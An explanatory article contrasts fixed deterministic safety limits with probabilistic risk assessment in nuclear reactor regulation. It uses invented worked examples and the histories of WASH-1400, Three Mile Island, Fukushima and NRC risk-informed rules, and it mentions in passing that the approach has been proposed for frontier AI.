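# Fixed safety limits and risk estimates in high-consequence engineering, and whether the pairing carries over to AI

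## Two ways to judge whether a dangerous machine is safe

High-consequence engineering is the design of machines, such as power reactors, nuclear submarines and airliners, whose worst accidents would kill many people or contaminate the land around them. Before such a machine runs, a regulator has to decide what evidence of safety is enough to license it. The regulator can't wait for operating experience to provide that evidence, because the worst accidents are rare and even one is too many.

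Engineers have two ways to judge whether a dangerous machine is safe, and the regulators of reactors, submarines and aircraft use both in some form. Under the deterministic approach, designers list events and show that the machine gets through each one without crossing a fixed limit. Under the probabilistic approach, analysts model as many accidents as they can think of and estimate how often each would happen. Reactors are a convenient example for learning the vocabulary because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, has defined much of it. Some researchers now propose the same two methods for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

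### Fixed limits and the list behind them

A fixed (or deterministic) limit is a rule that a design must satisfy for every event on a stated list, whatever the event's estimated probability. Deterministic methods, in the wording of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), assess safety "without consideration for event probability or frequency". The list is the design basis: the events and conditions that designers must show a plant or vehicle can withstand within its limits. (The legal definition, in the eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, part of the online US federal code, starts from the hardware instead. It covers the functions that each part must perform and the values that designers choose as reference bounds.)

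The events on a reactor's list are deliberately severe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives as examples the rupture of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that sends water through the core. The limits are set on physical quantities that an engineer can calculate. For instance, no transient (a lesser disturbance than an accident) may raise the pressure in the vessel and its attached piping above 110% of the design value.

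Designers must also meet the single failure criterion, which requires that a safety function still work when any one component of the system providing it has failed. In the usual procedure, which Johnson describes in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, designers postulate an accident such as a loss of coolant, assume that the most important component that would respond to it is unavailable, calculate what happens using conservative methods, and show that the core does not melt.

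An invented plant loses its ordinary cooling 0.1 times a year. It has two independent backup systems, each of which fails once in 100 demands. Fuel damage begins at 1,200 degrees, and the regulator has set the limit there. The list contains one event, the loss of ordinary cooling. Engineers assume that ordinary cooling has stopped and one backup has failed, then calculate how hot the fuel gets with only the other backup running. It reaches 900 degrees, so the plant passes. The calculation doesn't use the frequency of cooling loss or the failure rate of the backups.

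The 300 degrees to spare are the plant's safety margin, the distance between the worst value the analysis predicts and the value at which damage begins. A margin absorbs errors in the calculation. Defence in depth uses successive layers of protection so that losing one entirely does not by itself cause the accident. The French nuclear regulator, ASNR, counts the fuel cladding, the boundary of the primary cooling system and the containment as three barriers between the radioactive material and the environment in a pressurised water reactor. Layers protect best when they fail separately. Yllera (2011), in *Safety Assessment of Nuclear Installations*, a lecture for the International Atomic Energy Agency, tells assessors to check that layers are as independent as possible and to pay special attention to hazards that could damage more than one barrier at once.

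A deterministic safety result depends on its assumptions, so "deterministic" does not mean "certain". The NRC's glossary entry *Deterministic (probabilistic)* ties the word to the consequences of "a predetermined bounding subset of accident sequences". In the invented plant, the fuel stays below 1,200 degrees if the event is a loss of ordinary cooling, no more than one backup fails, the surviving backup delivers the flow that the engineers assumed, and their heat calculation is sound. The result does not cover events outside the predetermined subset.

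Likelihood also sometimes affects the choice of events, although the limit itself does not depend on it. According to a University of Idaho online textbook, the early American requirements rested mainly on experience, test results and expert judgment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* lets designers exclude certain effects of a pipe rupture from the design basis once an approved analysis shows that the rupture is extremely improbable.

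### Estimating how often things go wrong

Regulators saw early that fixed limits are practical. In *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, an NRC staff paper, Ernst (1978) conceded that the rule for pipe breaks ignores the probabilities of the break, the power loss and the extra failure, but counted it an advantage that such a rule is relatively easy to understand and regulate. Some in the industry thought such rules excessively conservative. Johnson instead objects that fixed limits treat fairly frequent events and rare catastrophic ones alike, and do not quantify the remaining risk. ASNR likewise finds that the method ranks risks poorly, because it draws attention to whichever accidents engineers have studied with pessimistic assumptions.

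A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. Outside the United States it is usually called a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, organises it around three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

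Analysts lay out the sequences in an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event, here the loss of ordinary cooling, and branches each time a protective system either works or fails. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence. The tree for the invented plant has three endpoints.

| After ordinary cooling stops | Calculation | Times a year | Fuel |
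|---|---|---|---|
| First backup works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Undamaged |
| First backup fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Undamaged |
| Both backups fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | Damaged |

The bottom row shows the plant's core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents that seriously damage the fuel per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

The 0.01 in the table is each backup's probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective system does not act when called on. Analysts often get this number from a fault tree, which runs in the opposite direction from an event tree. It starts with the failure, called the top event, and works back to the causes that could produce it alone or in combination. Suppose a backup fails if its pump does not start (0.005), its valve sticks (0.003), or its power supply is dead (0.002). Any one of these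 faults is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities, with a negligible correction for overlap, and gets 0.01. If the backup had two separate power supplies, both would have to be dead to cause a failure, so the analyst would multiply their probabilities.

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only when the failures are independent. If both backups shared one power supply, losing it would disable both at once. This is called a common-cause failure, and it would make the true frequency of damage higher than the product in the table.

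A frequency is an average, though it is often misread as a fixed interval. As Siu and colleagues explain, a yearly frequency of 0.05 does not mean that the event happens exactly every twenty years. The invented plant loses its cooling once in ten years on average, but if the losses occur at random, it has a 37% chance of going a given decade without one. For an event expected once in 100,000 years, the average interval is purely theoretical. The frequency is useful for calculating the chance of an accident over a given period or for comparing accident sequences.

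The two methods also call for different assumptions. In a fixed-limit analysis, engineers are deliberately pessimistic, often choosing what ASNR calls "envelope" cases, which are bad enough to cover a family of milder ones. A PRA should be realistic. Siu and colleagues cite the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, which wanted caution added when the decision is made, because basing a conservative decision on an already conservative estimate can lead to self-deception or wasted resources.

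### An event missing from the list

Now suppose the designers of the invented plant did not list a river flood higher than any in the local records. Such a flood reaches the plant 0.0001 times a year on average. It stops the ordinary pumps and disables both backups, so it always damages the fuel.

The flood does not change the result of the fixed test. The test still assumes that cooling stops and one backup fails, the fuel still peaks at 900 degrees, and the plant still passes. An analyst who includes the flood in a PRA adds 0.0001 to the earlier estimate of 0.00001 and gets 0.00011 damaging accidents a year, eleven times the earlier figure.

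This is slightly unfair to the fixed rules in American law. The Code of Federal Regulations counts several failures that result from a single occurrence as a single failure, so the plant would not have met the rules if anyone had listed the flood as a possible event. The same rules require designers to consider floods, starting from the most severe natural events historically reported for the site and its surroundings and adding margin for the limited accuracy and length of the record. But a century of records has only about a 1% chance of containing a flood as rare as this one, so protection against it would depend almost entirely on the margin.

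A PRA can fail in the same place. Suppose that the analyst has also overlooked the flood. The reported core damage frequency is then 0.00001, a reassuring number that is too low by a factor of eleven. In general the calculation is a sum,

$$F = \sum_i f_i \, p_i$$

where $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of initiating event $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the protections fail once it has happened. An overlooked event is a missing term, and the terms that remain give no sign of the gap. Siu and colleagues accept this openly: the thousands of sequences in a real PRA reduce the incompleteness of what engineers know without removing it.

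A risk estimate can also leave out a hazard because analysts use the same label differently. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* reports that some analysts include fires and floods that start inside a plant under "internal events", others exclude them, and others use the label without defining it. A reader given a core damage frequency "for internal events" may not know whether it includes those fires and floods.

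A margin in height might protect the invented plant from a flood that appears in nobody's analysis, because backup pumps installed well above the worst recorded flood would stay dry in many floods that nobody had predicted. The 300-degree temperature margin wouldn't help, because with no backup running the fuel keeps heating past 1,200 degrees. A separate barrier would help as well. If a containment that the water cannot disable holds in nine accidents out of ten, it cuts the frequency of radioactive releases tenfold, including those caused by a flood the analyst didn't know about. This is the best argument for keeping margins and layers even where the estimated risk is already low. PRA is still useful, since the analyst who did think of the flood learned something that the fixed test could not show. ASNR concludes that probabilistic studies should complement deterministic ones and not replace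 them.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

The figures in a PRA contain two kinds of uncertainty, which Siu and colleagues illustrate with a pump. Nobody can predict how many times the pump will fail in a series of trials, because the number varies randomly. Analysts call this uncertainty "aleatory". They call uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic", and it applies to the pump's underlying failure rate, which nobody knows exactly even after the trials. More testing reduces the uncertainty about the rate, but whether the pump starts next time is still a matter of chance. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds is partly the modeller's choice, but drawing it shows which uncertainties further research could reduce.

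Suppose the one-in-100 figure for the invented plant's backups comes from three failures in 300 test starts. A true rate between roughly 0.002 and 0.03 would fit that record reasonably well. If both backups have the same design, any error in that rate affects both, so the core damage frequency could be as low as 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.0000004 or as high as 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.00009. The high figure is more than 200 times the low one, even with fairly good test data.

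Analysts therefore often report a range. Siu and colleagues work through an example in which a plant's core damage frequency has a 90% chance of lying between 0.000001 and 0.0001 per year. The median is 0.00001, the same as the invented plant's figure, but the mean is 0.000027 because the small chance of a very bad value pulls the average up. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, so uncertainty counts somewhat against the plant. The higher mean still doesn't account for the flood, because the range covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the model, and the flood isn't in the model. The invented plant's actual frequency, 0.00011, is just above the top of the range. The OECD's nuclear agency, NEA (1992), attributes most of the uncertainty in these studies to a lack of detailed knowledge and considers it useful that they identify where engineers need to learn more, though they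 can do this only for gaps that somebody has noticed.

### What counts as an unacceptable event

Fixed limits and risk estimates are both used to prevent unacceptable events, but "unacceptable event" can mean three things. It can mean a forbidden physical state, such as fuel above 1,200 degrees or pressure above 110% of the design value, which a plant can enter without hurting anyone. It can mean a forbidden outcome, such as a release of radioactive material that reaches the public. Or it can mean an event that happens too often. In this third sense, no accident is ruled out absolutely, and the tolerable frequency falls as the consequences get worse. NEA describes a diagram of this relationship, the Farmer curve, which plots probability against consequence and divides the space into acceptable and prohibited regions.

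If both backups at the invented plant fail but the containment holds, the fuel has entered a forbidden state but the forbidden outcome has not occurred. Whether 0.00011 such accidents a year is too many depends on the ceiling. That rate is below a ceiling of one in 1,000 years but above a ceiling of one in 100,000 years. Real rules mix these meanings. One of the American design criteria requires the fuel to stay within specified limits during normal operation and any disturbance that engineers expect in the plant's life. Another requires the reactor's cooling boundary to have "an extremely low probability" of gross rupture, but gives no number.

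A numerical target can be ambiguous and hard to apply. Ernst records that an earlier target of one in a million per reactor-year had come to be read in two ways, as a limit on core melts and as a limit on accidents that exceed the federal guidelines for off-site radiation exposure. These limits differ because many core melts would stay within the guidelines, and other kinds of accident could exceed them. The accident under discussion, in which the reactor fails to shut down when it should, had been allotted a tenth of that target, or one in ten million. The draft loosened this to about one in a million and presented the new figure as an aiming point, because calculations to prove that a plant met it were difficult and controversial.

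## Power reactors: the accidents a plant must survive, and those its designers left out

The first American reactor regulators judged safety by a list of postulated accidents because they had no record of failures from which to calculate probabilities. They worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to the NRC. In 1947 the AEC set up a committee of experts to review its reactors, and the committee at first relied on distance. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short history for the NRC, the empty zone around a reactor had to have a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. At Hanford, the weapons site in Washington State, these zones crossed the site boundary, so the committee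 had to look for another basis for judging safety.

In 1953 the head of statistics at Hanford, which General Electric ran, proposed estimating the probability of a disaster by treating it as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, studying each link separately, and combining the results. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) still works roughly this way. Within eight months the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble thinking of all the ways a reactor could fail, and according to Bartel the statisticians did not know the reactors, nor the engineers the statistics.

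Later attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident were no more successful, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021). In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the real figure. When Congress asked for an update in 1964, the AEC obtained two new estimates. One, based on the limited operating data, was that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other combined data with judgment and put the yearly probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and AEC staff decided they were useless.

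So the AEC asked designers a question they could answer, which was whether the plant would survive a particular event. Designers postulated events they considered credible, such as the loss of outside power, and left out those they did not, such as a meteor strike. Deciding which events were credible still meant judging how probable they were, but designers did not have to put a number on that judgment.

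For a while the containment building was the final safeguard. In 1966 reviewers of two large proposed plants realised that a melted core might have enough energy to breach both the reactor vessel and the containment. Safety then depended much more on the emergency core cooling system, the pumps and tanks that refill the reactor after a leak. General Electric argued at the time that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The AEC kept the list. In January 1974, after a bitter public hearing on emergency cooling, it issued detailed rules for the accident that worried it most, the rupture of the largest pipe.

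### The large pipe break, step by step

The cooling water in a power reactor is far hotter than the ordinary boiling point, and much of it stays liquid only because it is under pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and the water flashes to steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the emergency system must get water back into the core before the fuel overheats.

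The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50* tells engineers how to calculate whether it does. They build up the accident like this:

1. The largest pipe snaps in two instantly and water escapes from both ends. Engineers also try smaller breaks, lengthwise splits and several assumptions about how freely the water escapes, looking for the combination that makes the fuel hottest.
2. Before the break the reactor has been running continuously at 102% of its licensed power. The extra 2% allows for instrument error.
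3. The plant loses its connection to the grid. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, reviewers check that the plant's own supplies can still cope if one part of them also fails.
4. The most damaging single failure takes out part of the emergency cooling equipment. Only what remains may cool the core.
5. The fuel gives off 1.2 times the decay heat in a draft industry standard from 1971, which the engineers must read at its values for fuel that has been running for an infinite time.

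The physical assumptions are also pessimistic. In one common type of reactor, some emergency cooling water can bypass the core and flow out through the break, so engineers must subtract all the water injected during that period. Once the calculation shows that boiling water has stopped cooling a spot on a fuel rod effectively, engineers can't assume that effective cooling resumes there while the reactor is still emptying, even if their model predicts it. When the water later rises through the core at less than an inch per second, they must assume that only steam is cooling the fuel. According to an NRC paper, there are about 40 such required or acceptable features.

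The engineers then compare the results with five criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. In the table, "cladding" means the zirconium-alloy tube that holds the fuel.

| What the engineers calculate | What the rule allows |
|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | No more than 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Cladding oxidation | No more than 17% of the original thickness at any point |
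| Hydrogen from the cladding | No more than 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | Core temperature stays acceptably low, and heat removal continues for as long as the radioactivity requires |

Hot zirconium reacts with steam, giving off hydrogen and more heat. The reaction also leaves the metal brittle, so the tubes could shatter when cold water reaches them. A heap of broken fuel is much harder to cool than an orderly array of rods. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) concludes that regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for whether water can still cool the core. Engineers can calculate a temperature more easily than they can predict the shape of a damaged core.

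*Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), a proposed NRC rule, cited research that had found new ways for cladding to become brittle during this kind of accident. The 2,200°F and 17% limits were still in the federal code in July 2026. A plant can therefore meet these limits even though researchers know they are incomplete surrogates for damage.

The distance to the limit can also be small. As of 2007, the calculated peak for the worst break at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona was 2,110°F, 90 degrees below the limit. Much of the protection comes from the pessimistic inputs to the calculation. Even so, if an owner finds a mistake or makes a change that moves the peak by more than 50°F, the law requires a report to the NRC within 30 days, with a proposed schedule for a new analysis or other action.

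### Why 59 computer runs can be enough

Since September 1988, the NRC has let plant owners choose between the conservative assumptions prescribed in Appendix K and a realistic model. Owners who use a realistic model must check it against experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show what the Code of Federal Regulations calls "a high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the criteria. Engineers call this method "best estimate plus uncertainty".

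Bucalossi (2010), in *Application of Advanced Safety Methods*, a report on an international meeting of specialists, credits the method to decades of experiments and to cheap computing. He also gives a commercial motive, which is that the older calculations were too pessimistic to let owners raise the power of their plants. NRC commissioner Asselstine pointed out in the Federal Register (1988) that the change would allow a 5 to 10% increase in the radioactive material that a core meltdown could release. A more accurate calculation of one accident can thus increase the consequences of a worse one, while the plant still meets its safety limits.

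The rule doesn't put a number on "high". Analysts usually aim for a "95/95" bound, a temperature that they are 95% confident is at least as high as 95% of the possible results. To find one, they give each uncertain input, such as the decay heat or the rate at which water escapes, a probability distribution. A computer draws one random value for each input, simulates the accident and records the peak cladding temperature. The analysts run 59 of these simulations and use the highest temperature as the bound.

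Call $T$ the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Any single run has a 0.95 chance of falling below $T$. The hottest of 59 runs is below $T$ only if every one of them is, and the chance of that is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

which is just under 5%. So there is a better than 95% chance that at least one run reached $T$, and therefore that the hottest run is a safe upper estimate of it. With 58 runs, the chance of falling short would be 5.1%, slightly too high. The calculation works whatever the shape of the distribution of temperatures and however many inputs are uncertain, which matters when each simulation is expensive.

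Suppose the hottest of the 59 runs peaks at 2,050°F. The plant passes, because this bound is below the 2,200°F limit. Up to 5% of possible accidents could still be hotter than 2,050°F, and the method doesn't show by how much. The method also requires the analysts to accept their first set of runs. If they ran three sets and reported the one with the lowest peak, the chance that their bound was too low would rise from about 5% to about 14%.

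This adds statistics to a fixed-limit test without turning it into a PRA. The analysts still assume that the pipe has broken and compare the resulting temperature with 2,200°F. They estimate how uncertain they are about that temperature, but not how often pipes break, so even a very precise temperature estimate would not show whether the large break was the accident to worry about.

### The accidents that turned out to matter more

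The AEC commissioned a study of that question in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it with Saul Levine of the AEC's staff. The NRC published the final version in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. A team of nearly 60 people studied two reactors. The team combined event trees with fault trees, which Wellock considers the study's key innovation, then modeled how radioactive material would spread and whom it would harm.

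Many people at the AEC expected good news. Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences before he had done much of the fault-tree work. The August 1974 draft put the probability of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost sixty times the figure that regulators had long repeated. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have one core melt every 170 years on average. But the team also found that most core melts would do much less harm to the public than earlier studies had suggested.

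The large pipe break contributed little to the total, while small leaks, human error and failures from a shared cause contributed far more. Small leaks contribute more because they happen more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and a small one leaks once in 300 years, and that emergency cooling fails one time in 100 in either case. Small leaks would then melt the core about 33 times as often as large breaks. Unlike a large break, a small leak can also leave the pressure too high for some emergency pumps to push water in, and it gives operators hours in which to make mistakes.

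Levine soon used the study to argue that some regulations were too strict and others inadequate. The team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important accident, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

Critics attacked the study's numbers so strongly that the NRC appointed a panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended wider use of it, but were much more critical of the results. According to an NRC summary, the panel could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the stated error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The panel also criticised the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, the optimistic assumptions about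 evacuation, and the decision to consider only reactors running at full power. It was most critical of the study's executive summary, which compared the uncertain risk of reactor accidents with the well-measured risk of events such as air crashes.

The panel's criticism concerned how much anyone could know about the risk. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the panel had no reason to think Rasmussen's study had either overstated or understated it.

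Industry researchers thought they could say more than the panel. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* set the panel's findings beside reviews by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Its analysts judged that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. But they also found the study's error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, and so seem to have conceded the panel's main point. A 1981 article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, also titled *WASH-1400*, used the operating record to argue that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate. It also cited an EPRI conclusion that the error bounds were not necessarily "greatly" understated.

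In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute figures. Newspapers reported that the agency had called its own safety study unreliable. The finding about small leaks depended little on those figures because it came from comparing accidents with each other. But regulators had done little with it when a leak of this kind led to the Three Mile Island accident two months later.

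### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Backup pumps should have taken over, but a maintenance problem kept them from delivering water. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed to lower it, but then stuck open.

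An indicator in the control room showed the valve had closed, so the operators didn't realise the reactor was losing water through it. They cut back the emergency cooling because they believed the system was too full. Steam formed in the cooling system and the main pumps began to shake, so the operators switched them off. Part of the core melted. The containment held, and people living nearby received no significant dose of radiation.

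This small loss of coolant began with an ordinary disturbance and involved a shared maintenance fault, a stuck valve, a misleading indicator and human error. Wellock credits the Reactor Safety Study with identifying the weaknesses behind it. The fixed rules did cover small leaks, since Appendix K already required engineers to analyse a range of break sizes, but they concentrated on whether the equipment could cope with the leak after one further failure. Engineers did not have to show that the core would survive several failures together with operators who misunderstood the accident and turned the cooling down.

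The emergency cooling system could have kept the core covered if the operators had left it alone. The extra 20% of decay heat and the other pessimistic assumptions had helped make the system powerful, but they did not protect against someone throttling it.

The accident is weaker evidence about the study's numbers. At one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years, a hundred reactors running for five years would have had about a 3% chance of one. An accident so early in the industry's history gives some reason to suspect that the rate was higher, but a single event can't establish a frequency, and the Lewis panel had been right that nobody knew the figure well. By Bartel's account of a 2015 lecture, Robert Budnitz, who had served on the panel, judged that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". That judgment applies better to the accidents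 the study analysed in detail than to earthquakes and fires, which the panel had found inadequately treated. Research on both expanded after 1979.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The list of events a plant must survive also includes natural hazards, and designers have to choose how large a hazard to plan for. At Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, they chose a tsunami height. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised that height since the original licence, but it was still below the ground the reactor buildings stood on, so in the design analysis the buildings stayed dry.

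An earthquake in 1896 sent a devastating tsunami into the coast north of Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tried a different assumption, that a similar earthquake could happen off Fukushima itself, and calculated that the wave would be high enough to flood the ground around the reactors. According to Japan's official inquiries, managers considered the assumption unproven, asked for a further study by civil engineers, and did not build new defences while they waited.

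On 11 March 2011 a very large earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The designers had planned for such an event, and the running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami arrived that was far higher than the design figure and roughly as high as the wave in the 2008 calculation. It swamped the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the plant and flooded generators and electrical switchboards in low-lying rooms. Some units also lost their batteries, and with them most of the control room instruments. The cores of three reactors melted. Hot zirconium reacted with steam on a scale far beyond the pipe-break limits, producing hydrogen that exploded and wrecked several reactor buildings.

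The generators, batteries and pumps were separate protections on a diagram of the plant, but several of them would fail if the same ground flooded. As in the pipe-break analysis, American reviewers assume that the grid and one part of the plant's own supply have failed. The flood disabled nearly all of the plant's own supply at once. Older NRC guidance had warned that a blackout could have severe consequences because so many heat-removal systems depend on alternating current, but even its definition of a blackout assumed that equipment fed from the batteries might still have power.

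One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, and operators used it to keep Units 5 and 6 under control. It needed no seawater pump and stood above the worst of the flooding. Redundancy helped there because the spare generator's cooling and location made it less vulnerable to the wave than the others.

The height of the wave mattered so much because the damage was not proportional to it. A tsunami just below the level of the site would have left the generators and switchboards in the buildings dry, but the actual wave, a few metres higher, disabled almost everything. Engineers call this a cliff edge. Bucalossi reports a recommendation that analysts vary their inputs over a realistic range and look for abrupt changes of this kind, though he discusses it for reactor transients, not tsunamis. Analysts can do the same check for flood height without knowing how likely the wave is. They need only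 assume that the water comes in and walk around the plant to see what would get wet.

TEPCO's failure combined two mistakes that need different remedies. The first was a wrong limit, which the designers based on too short a record of earthquakes and tsunamis, much like the flood limit at the invented plant. People can make this mistake in good faith, and even perfect compliance with the fixed rule won't reveal it. Better geology would have helped, and so would margins and equipment that could survive a higher wave than expected.

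The second mistake was to leave the plant as it was after somebody had calculated that higher wave. The 2008 calculation gave the size of a wave from an assumed earthquake, but not how often such an earthquake would occur. That made it closer to a proposed new entry on the list of accidents the plant had to survive, so the common description of the mistake as ignoring a risk estimate is only partly accurate. The managers could reasonably question whether the entry belonged on the list. They were much less reasonable in leaving the plant exposed until they had an answer, since watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have been useful either way.

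Correcting the second mistake takes a rule about what an owner must do with bad news. A better calculation wouldn't help, because the existing one was already good enough to act on. American owners have such a rule for the pipe break. If the calculated temperature changes by 50°F, they must tell the regulator within 30 days. A similar rule for flood heights would have required TEPCO to report its result to the Japanese regulator in 2008, but TEPCO reported it only days before the tsunami.

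## Power reactors: how regulators combine fixed limits with risk estimates

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission's recommendations led the NRC to state how safe it wanted reactors to be, which it did in a 1986 policy statement on safety goals. The statement did not have the force of a regulation. According to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), it mainly influenced the guidelines NRC staff use to decide whether existing plants must add protections, known as "backfit" decisions.

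The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) summarises the goals as limiting the risk from a reactor to 0.1% of the other risks that the public faces. If a person's chance of dying in an ordinary accident is one in 2,000 a year, for example, a nearby reactor may add a one in two million chance of prompt death a year. A separate objective covers later deaths from cancer.

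Checking a plant directly against these goals would require modeling how radioactive material spreads and whom it harms, which adds uncertainty. The NRC therefore normally uses two frequencies that are easier to calculate: core damage frequency as a proxy for cancer risk, and large early release frequency as a proxy for the risk of prompt death. Large early release frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that release radioactive material on a large scale before people nearby can shelter or leave. The staff's benchmarks are 0.0001 per reactor-year for core damage and 0.00001 for large early releases.

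The goals concern harm to people, so a reactor whose containment always held could meet them even if its core melted fairly often. NRC (2000), a record of the commissioners' votes on revising the statement, includes the staff's view that no safety goal covered preventing core damage. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards had proposed adding one, set at a core damage frequency of 0.0001 a year. The 2018 guide still relies on the 1986 statement and uses that figure as a benchmark.

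The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), another policy statement, set out how PRA should fit in with the fixed rules. It called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, provided that PRA complemented the deterministic approach and supported defence in depth. Staff were to use PRA to reduce unnecessary conservatism and, where appropriate, to justify new requirements. Plants still had to obey existing rules until the NRC changed them.

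### Five principles, one of them a number

The 2018 guide, better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, puts that policy into practice. The NRC first issued it in 1998. It is for owners who want to change their plant's licensing basis, the set of rules, conditions and commitments on which the licence rests. Owners may use another method if they can justify it. Under the guide, a change should satisfy five principles:

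1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It leaves sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

Owners use a PRA mainly to show that they meet the fourth principle. They calculate how much the change would add to each of the two frequencies and compare the results with these guidelines, all per reactor-year.

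| Added core damage frequency | Added large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.000001 | Below 0.0000001 | Considers it, even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 0.0001 for core damage and 0.00001 for large early releases |
| Above 0.00001 | Above 0.000001 | Would not normally consider it |

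The NRC deliberately keeps some discretion near the boundaries because PRA models are approximate. An owner whose figure is just over a boundary can argue that the calculation was pessimistic or left out a benefit. The guideline is stricter when the party applying it has an interest in the answer, as when an owner uses a process that lets it approve its own changes. If the figure is over the guideline, that owner may not argue that the guideline is met, but it can send the case to the NRC.

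### A request to test a pump less often

The operator of a hypothetical plant with a core damage frequency of 0.00002 a year asks to test an emergency pump every three months instead of every month. An idle pump can develop a fault that nobody notices until the next test. On average, the fault will have been present for half the interval between tests.

Suppose such faults arise once in 100 years. With monthly tests, the pump is secretly broken for 0.01 × 1/24, or about 0.0004, of the time. With quarterly tests, the fraction is 0.01 × 1/8, or about 0.00125. Suppose also that accidents in which this pump is the last protection against core damage happen 0.0006 times a year. The longer interval then adds

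$$0.0006 \times (0.00125 - 0.00042) \approx 0.0000005$$

core-damaging accidents a year. The plant's total rises from 0.00002 to 0.0000205, an increase of 2.5%. The addition is half of what the first row of the table allows.

The owner must also pass the test for large early releases. The first row allows an increase of 0.0000001, a fifth of 0.0000005, so the request stays in that row only if fewer than one in five of the added accidents would lead to such a release. A pump that also feeds the sprays protecting the containment might not qualify, because its failure would both make a core melt more likely and weaken the containment.

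Even if both figures pass, the owner needs an exemption if a regulation requires monthly tests. The owner must also show, among other things, that the safety analysis for the large pipe break still holds. Suppose the monthly test measures how much water the pump delivers as well as whether it starts. A worn pump might start every time but deliver less water than that analysis assumes. If the PRA counts the pump as working whenever it starts, the calculated risk would hardly change, but in a real pipe break the fuel would get hotter than the analysis predicts. The owner would need some other way to check the flow.

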